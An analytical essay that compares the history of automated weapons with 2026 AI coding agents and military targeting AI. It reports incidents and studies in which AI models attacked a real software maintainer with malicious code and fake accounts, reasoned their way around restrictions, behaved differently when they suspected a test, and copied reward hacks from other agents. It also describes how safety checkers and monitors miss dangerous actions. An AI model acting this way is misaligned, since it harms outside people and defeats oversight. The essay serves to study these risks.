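Human control is meaningful, they say, only if operators understand how the machine picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around them, and can question what the machine recommends. The crew in Tehran did not meet at least the last two conditions. They had about ten seconds to decide, could not reach their superiors and had been told to expect cruise missiles. The launcher was probably in manual mode, but leaving the decision to fire to a person gave the passengers very little protection.

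Bode and Watts are convincing about individual accidents but less so about a long decline in human control, because they have no measure of how much control people had over earlier weapons. In the 1860s, crews already had no control over a contact mine after they left it.

Armed forces have also taken some control back. Brookings reports that Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. But both fatal errors of 2003 fell into these two categories, so this rule alone would not have saved either aircraft.

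### Few cases and closed records

All these arguments rely on a small number of accidents, too few to show which theory is right. Most are American, partly because the United States publishes more than other countries. Ding wanted to include foreign cases but lacked the interviews and archives. Bode told Ruigrok that armed forces keep much of what they do secret, and that more reports on air defence appeared after friendly-fire accidents. Researchers therefore know far more about accidents than about routine operations, and very little about countries that don't disclose their accidents.

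The modern studies are also less independent than they look, because Ding, Kahn and colleagues, Bode and Watts, and an article in Breaking Defense all rely heavily on Hawley for what happened inside the Patriot units. He is probably the best witness available, but their agreement with him does not independently confirm his account.

Accounts of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents still disagree about basic facts. Brookings dates the loss of the Tornado to 22 March 2003, Ding to 23 March, and Bode and Watts to 24 March. Breaking Defense says the batteries were firing automatically, whereas the British inquiry describes the crew deciding to fire. Ding puts Patriot's share of friendly-fire incidents at 25 per cent, while most others put it at 18, because he counts an American pilot's attack on a Patriot battery that had not fired at anyone.

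## Where the record applies to AI agents and military AI today

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent roughly as an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code, using other software or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It has published unusually detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code but, like the Bureau of Ordnance, it is judging its own product.

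A user types an instruction, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

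Users who knew their subject well got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices, and succeeded about twice as often by the strictest measure. The US Army had assumed the opposite about Patriot when it gave a more automatic system to less experienced crews.

Until August 2026, Claude Code worked by default in semi-automatic mode, asking for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also let it run in automatic mode and interrupt if they saw something wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced "auto mode" as the new default for most subscribers. In this form of automatic mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

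### Approval that becomes routine

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user would approve 97.

In a more informative experiment, reported in the August announcement, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

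The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

The decline resembles the one Mackworth measured with his clock, but the testers started from a far lower level. They were busy with a task and had no hint that the requests mattered, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so the experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are when they do.

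A Patriot crew had seconds to judge a rare recommendation and lacked the information to question it. A programmer whose AI agent asks to run a command can take as long as he likes, and can usually find out what the command does. But his attention runs out, so he is more like Mackworth's bored watchers than the soldiers who shot down the Tornado.

Some of the trust may be reasonable. In early 2026 new users ran about 20 per cent of their sessions with full automatic approval, and experienced users more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere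 else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users were watching closely. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. And users who got poor results from an agent may have quit before they became experienced.

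There is better evidence that people pay attention when a decision seems worth it. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This fits Robert Work's view that a person should make the decision at the start and let the machine complete the sequence. That is a sensible way to delegate software work that is easy to undo. Clicking through dozens of requests is worse than either careful checking or open automation, because it looks like supervision but provides little of it.

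### Permissions that widen by degrees

A user who is tired of approving commands can write a rule that lets the agent run some of them without asking. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. About 5 per cent of users allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything that ran through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

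These users decided to stop answering questions about Python. Probably few of them deliberately decided to give an agent control of their computer, but the rule covers far more than its name suggests, much as Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also covered a Tornado jet coming in to land.

Bode and Watts argued that air defence crews lost control through small steps like these, but had no way to measure it. Anthropic's figures provide a measure for one product over a few months, and they also show longer runs without supervision. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases, so it probably reflects changing habits as well as better software. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

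Results also improved, at least inside the company. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are a better reason to trust the agent than the Army had for trusting Patriot after 1991.

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that one model had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That success rate is a poor reason to stop checking the model's work, and Anthropic acknowledges that such tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences.

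Permissions can also narrow again. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, because they would let commands skip the check entirely, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

### Rare errors at high volume

Suppose (the figures are invented, apart from the ten actions per instruction) that a programmer gives an agent 50 instructions a day and that one action in 10,000 would do serious harm. The agent takes 500 actions a day. If each of n actions has a probability p of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

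1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives about a 5 per cent chance that the agent takes a harmful action on any one day. The programmer could easily work for two weeks without trouble and conclude that the agent is safe. His employer, with 1,000 programmers like him, would face about 50 harmful actions a day.

The next table adds two of Anthropic's measurements. In one small test, the automatic check missed 17 per cent of real actions that overstepped a user's instructions. About 0.8 per cent of agents' actions in general appear to be irreversible.

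| Scale | Actions | Harmful actions attempted | Missed by the check | Missed and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programmer, one day | 500 | 0.05 | 0.009 | Under 0.001 |
| One programmer, 250 days | 125,000 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 programmers, one day | 500,000 | 50 | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 programmers, 250 days | 125 million | 12,500 | 2,125 | 17 |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because harmful actions are more likely than average to be irreversible. Even so, most of the protection in this example comes from being able to undo mistakes, which a Patriot battery's crew could not do.

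The check also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. In the invented company, that would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day, against 41 or 42 harmful actions correctly blocked, so only about 2 per cent of alarms would be right. Most would be false because harmful actions are rare, just as Patriot crews met so many false targets because real ones were rare.

Anthropic could have made the check more cautious by using its first stage alone, a quick filter that missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions but wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. The designers of the Mark 37 torpedo made a similar trade-off with slow-moving echoes.

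A person who received every alarm would soon stop reading them, so the agent first looks for a safer way to do the job. The user takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore leads to little more than a second attempt.

### Tests unlike real use

The 17 per cent figure comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The same check missed only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The rates may differ partly because leaking data is a different kind of danger from overstepping an instruction.

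In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Test designers tend to invent clear crimes, such as data theft, which leave much less room for that mistake than the vague instructions real users give.

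Anthropic's later tests were better designed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check, let Anthropic strengthen it, and then attacked it again using some examples Anthropic had never seen. The check's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. By contrast, the Newport torpedo station relied on its own faulty depth recorder.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks had been tuned on an older model, and an attacker who tunes them on the current one may do better. Similarly, the US Navy's post-war torpedoes did worse once the target was free to evade.

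In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The gap is encouraging but harder to interpret than the controlled experiment, because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm. The experiment is stronger evidence that the check outperforms users who approve actions out of habit.

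### Blame for the last person to click

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the researcher Madeleine Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a system they do not really control. This was much the position of the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for failing to abort an interceptor.

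Approval requests create the same conditions in an office. After 50 requests, about 19 in 20 of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. An employer who disciplined someone for doing so would be punishing what nearly anyone would have done. The makers of these tools know about the problem. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, published by the coding company Cursor, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. When the makers can predict a mistake this well, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval process or chose to rely on it.

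Responsibility is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another, which passes part of it to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent has no money for damages, so a company would have to pay them. Frequent stops would also bring back the approval problem.

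*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that ties each agent to a responsible human owner. The credential would solve the problem Newberry saw in 1906, when nobody could prove whose mine had sunk a ship. But it would only identify the owner, who might have had no realistic chance to prevent the harm.

### Proposals and their older counterparts

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insiders who might make mistakes or be controlled by an attacker. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his seven principles. Companies already give powerful employees an identity and limited privileges, and log what they do. Nadella wants them to do the same for models, keep the controls outside the model, and let an authorised person stop a model in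 the middle of a task. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would benefit if companies followed this advice, but the advice fits the record well.

The Google DeepMind paper is broader. Its framework includes how reversible a task is, how serious a failure would be and how easy the result is to check. If nobody can check the result, the person or agent delegating the task should keep splitting it until each part can be checked. The paper reports no experiment, and some of the mechanisms it relies on, such as markets in which agents bid for work, would first have to exist on a large scale.

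| Measure today | Who proposes it | Older counterpart | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that expires | Tomašev and colleagues; *Who is the 'I' in AI?* | The Mark 24 torpedo's ten-minute battery | Worked: the torpedo could not keep hunting for days as a drifting mine could |
| Access only to what the task needs | Tomašev and colleagues | The Mark 24's depth ceiling; Patriot's automatic mode for ballistic missiles only | The ceiling mostly worked; Patriot's limit failed when the computer saw a missile that did not exist |
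| Emergency brake | Nadella | The power to abort a Patriot interceptor | Failed in 2003: the officer did not use it in time |
| No model checks its own work | Nadella | Newport's depth recorder | Failed: the recorder had the same error as the torpedo |
| Extra effort before a risky approval | Tomašev and colleagues | Patriot launchers on standby | Failed: the order to get ready fired the missile |
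| Tamper-proof records | Nadella | The data tapes of USS *Vincennes* | Worked for the inquiry, but too late for the passengers |
| Prompt disclosure of failures | Nadella | Israel's warning about Patriot's clock | Failed: the Army's own warning to its units was too vague |
| Some tasks kept for people, to preserve their skill | Tomašev and colleagues | Constant training on aircraft carriers | Worked while it lasted; risks rose when the Navy cut it |

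Expiry is the most dependable of these measures because nobody has to notice a problem for it to work. A brake needs somebody who is watching and knows when to use it, as Wiener pointed out in 1960. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning, so there may be nobody watching while they run. An automatic cut-off suits that case better. For example, when Claude Code runs without a user present, it ends the session if its actions are repeatedly blocked.

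Auto mode only partly satisfies the principle that no model should check its own work. The checking model is separate and receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. But at launch both models came from the same company and could have missed the same problems.

Requiring extra effort from people before they approve an action is the hardest measure to get right. Because constant demands for attention produce alarm fatigue, Tomašev and colleagues would reserve the extra effort for uncertain or critical actions. That depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic concedes that it may not be asking at the right moments. Unlike torpedoes, agents also sometimes work around a restriction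 instead of stopping.

### The speed of AI targeting in 2026

Military staff now face approval decisions with far more at stake. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026), published on the legal site Just Security, discusses the American war with Iran that began in February 2026. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was ten times the number staff could process before the military adopted Maven, software that uses AI to help find and choose targets.

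A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, compared with one about every 14 minutes at the old rate. Each target could still have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people can review targets at the same time. Giving every target half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could provide. Planners may also have studied many of the targets before the war. The quality of review is hard to judge from the number of targets without knowing how many reviewers there were and what evidence they had.

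Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Tornado case supports the witnesses, because a person approved that shot too.

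In the worst known case of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible. According to Common Dreams, House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Their letter is not evidence that it did, and AI may have had no role in the strike. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a similar letter from senators, who fear that the Pentagon has put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

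Wilbanks and Chappell accept the argument for the software that faster analysis could sometimes help protect civilians, for example if staff used the time saved to recheck doubtful targets. The danger is that commanders will instead use that time to strike more targets.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Delegates to its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They postponed the choice between a binding and a non-binding instrument until the draft is finished.

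Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding protocol. They and most other participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections. It also argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. The conference works by consensus, so a few military powers were able to block the majority.

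Jurist reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". He had a point, since the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged governments to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Afterwards, the organisation regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

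The planned follow-up to the 1907 Hague conference never met. The Geneva experts have firm dates, but the governments that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

### Rules about mechanisms and rules about effects

The experts will have to decide what their text covers. United Nations guidance describes an autonomous weapon by its mechanism, as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A system that recommends 1,000 targets a day to officers who approve each one would fall outside this description, just as magnetic mines fell outside the 1907 Convention's wording on "automatic contact" mines.

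A draft of the defence bill in the US House of Representatives would instead require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording defines the AI it covers by its effect on a decision, so it includes Maven whether or not a person gives the final approval.

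A rule requiring a physical mechanism is easier to check than one requiring "meaningful human control", which an inspector can't confirm by looking around a command post. If the rule requires mines to have a switch that disarms them, an inspector can open a mine and look for the switch. When the rule requires human control, officials may settle for "a warm body" at the controls, as Hawley found with Patriot.

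Coding agents show the same trade-off on a small scale. A rule that permits Python programs is simple to apply but restricts almost nothing. Auto mode classifies commands by what they would do, which covers far more, but in one test it misclassified about one in six dangerous actions.

The experts could combine the two by using effect to define the scope of their text and then setting measurable limits. The one-hour limit of 1907 would have worked for any drifting mine if the delegates had not tied it to one kind of trigger. For targeting software, a comparable limit might be a cap on the number of targets one officer may approve in an hour, or a duty to consult evidence that did not come from the software. The scope would still need careful drafting, because a weather forecast can also materially influence a decision to attack and so might be covered unintentionally.

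## Where AI agents differ from earlier self-guiding machines

Many of the safeguards on older machines worked because the machines could do very little. A Mark 24 torpedo had one kind of sensor, one task and a battery that lasted about ten minutes. An AI agent may have a web browser, a command line, an email account and several passwords, and it can combine them in ways its owner never considered. Its task may be as open as "find out why sales fell". It runs until it reports that the task is complete, somebody stops it, or it uses up the budget its operator set.

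Operating limits are harder to set for an AI agent. The Mark 24's ceiling worked because depth mostly separated friend from enemy, but an agent's useful and harmful actions often go through the same tool. The command that publishes a repair to a program can also publish malicious code, and no simple measurement separates the two. Distance also offers little protection, since an agent with internet access can reach a stranger's software project as easily as a file on its owner's computer. A limit on running time still works, but somebody has to choose it, whereas a torpedo's battery ran down on its own.

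### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, British investigators could read the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and point out that they were too broad. An AI model contains no such list of rules. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its answers score well, and they can only partly explain its behavior. Even the checkers programs of the 1950s that learned applied their weights to factors a programmer had chosen and named.

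Inspection therefore gives less protection. An inspector can check a mine for its safety switch, but a model's files are mostly long lists of numbers. To learn why a model did something, investigators have to put it in many slightly different situations and count how often it does each thing, much as psychologists do with people.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to do this after one of its tests went wrong. It had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were off.

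On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the other 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

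Mythos 5 had described the maintainer in its written reasoning as a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 statements to the summary the model was working from, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

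With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when the researchers let it carry on with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25. The plain prohibition worked far better than evidence, but a 12% failure rate would still be too high for a weapon to pass inspection.

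The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task.

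The USS *Vincennes* inquiry found a similar failing in a person when it concluded that an operator had distorted the evidence to fit an attack he already believed was happening. Earlier machines such as mines and torpedoes had no beliefs, so their designers had to worry about this failing only in the crew. Delegating to an AI agent can introduce it into the machine as well.

### Going round a restriction

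An AI agent that meets an obstacle usually looks for another way to reach its goal, whereas a contact mine whose cable snapped did not look for another way to reach a ship. This persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, but the agent may also treat a prohibition as one more obstacle. In 1960 Wiener worried about a machine that pursues the purpose people gave it instead of the one they wanted. His worry fits this behaviour better than it fitted the torpedoes of his time.

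Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

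*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) describes how a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police objected more to the two months Anthropic took to find and report it than to the tip itself. The model was old and modest, so the problem is not limited to the most capable ones.

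These incidents do not show how often such things happen in ordinary use, because AISI and Anthropic were looking for dangerous abilities, and models being tested for hacking are supposed to try hard to break into things. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models' instructions also described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

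To find out whether Mythos 5 was an exception, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, most of them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Maker | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
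| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

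Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, and the researchers think it might have attacked more often in longer runs. The memory limit restricted it much as a battery limits a torpedo's range, although nobody had put the limit there as a safeguard.

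### Machines that recognise a test

A torpedo behaved the same on a test range as in battle, apart from the effects of different water and targets. When trials of Aegis were unrealistic, the crews could guess when an attack was coming. An AI model can itself pick up clues that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so a test would exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, which makes its score of 32 per cent hard to interpret. But a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, and then the test would hide the danger. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much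 more often.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model attacks in a share p of the runs in which it does not suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in a share s of all runs, the researchers will observe attacks at this rate:

observed rate = (1 − s) × p

Suppose a model suspects that 90 per cent of runs are tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10 per cent of the rest. Testers would then see attacks in 1 per cent of all runs. More runs would make that overall figure more precise but would not reveal the 10 per cent rate in unsuspected runs. Even if recognising tests had no effect on behaviour, Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 1 per cent.

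Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the later models' results to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published rates are not enough to tell them apart. In earlier work on sabotage, AISI had warned that a sophisticated model might misbehave only when it was likely to succeed, which a test could easily miss.

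A bad result in a test is still worth taking seriously. OpenAI has reported that in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, models' reasoning suggested that they thought they were in a simulation, although the use was real. A model that attacks people it classes as simulated may therefore attack real people by mistake, as Mythos 5 did in July. Trials still need to be realistic, as they did for earlier machines, but they must now seem real to the machine as well as the crew.

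### Cheating that spreads

Mark 6 torpedo exploders could share a design fault, but one exploder's failure did not make the next more likely to fail. AI agents increasingly work in teams, reading each other's messages and building on each other's work, so one agent can copy another's bad solution.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

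In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents who saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

A low cheating rate for single agents therefore offers a team little protection. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69 per cent. Once that cheat passes the check, most teammates who see it are likely to copy it.

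Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat used one. Since the correct program always failed, agents could learn a way to pass even from a rejected cheat. Wording also mattered. When a sentence stated that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams who were not given the sentence. The writer of such a sentence might mean only to explain the procedure, as the Patriot officer meant only "prepare" by "ready".

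Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. This time, no program carried an "accepted" label. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

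Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore be a useful substitute for the limit that a battery running down put on earlier machines.

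The experiments covered a narrow range of conditions. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test that an honest program could not pass. Models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so no company can assume that its models won't copy them.

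Something similar seems to have happened outside a planned experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation cautions that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad conduct more than caused it.

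People have always been able to mislead each other in this way, as the crew of *Vincennes* did. Navies tried to contain such errors by dividing jobs among several people. Adding agents to check each other is an equivalent remedy only if the checkers cannot see and copy the behaviour they are checking.

### Safety that rests on limited ability

Engineers built the Mark 24's depth ceiling on purpose. Current AI models are fairly safe partly because they cannot yet do some harmful things well, which is less dependable than a deliberate limit.

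Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering its models as of July, concluded that they posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what their developers intended. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

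The METR reviewers had no independent access to the models and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a separate investigation would have provided. Because Anthropic had a strong incentive to make its best case in the document they read, their criticism is harder to dismiss.

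If a machine is safe only because it lacks the ability to do harm, that safeguard disappears as the machine improves, even if nobody makes a mistake. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, found that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated R&D, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. A navy that approved a torpedo could expect the same design to behave much the same way ten years later, but approval of an AI model applies only to that model, and its successor may arrive within months.

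### What is easier with an agent

An AI agent can also leave a record of every command and much of its written reasoning, an advantage no older machine had. A drifting mine that sank a ship destroyed the evidence of who had laid it. After three incidents in outside tests came to light, Anthropic searched its records for more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which an AI model reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The scan found no further incident as severe as the four already known.

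The search also shows that a log is useful only if someone looks in the right part of it. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light only in August. The reasoning recorded in a log may also mislead. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

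Investigators can also question a model and rerun its decisions. Nobody could replay the last seven minutes of Flight 655 with the same crew and one fact changed. AISI ran 225 replays for each of ten models and found that Mythos 5 often gave the right answer to a direct question while doing the wrong thing. This suggests a practical safeguard: asking a separate copy of the model whether a risky action is acceptable before it happens, and blocking the action if the answer is no. Blocking is necessary because in the replays the correct judgement alone did not stop the attack.

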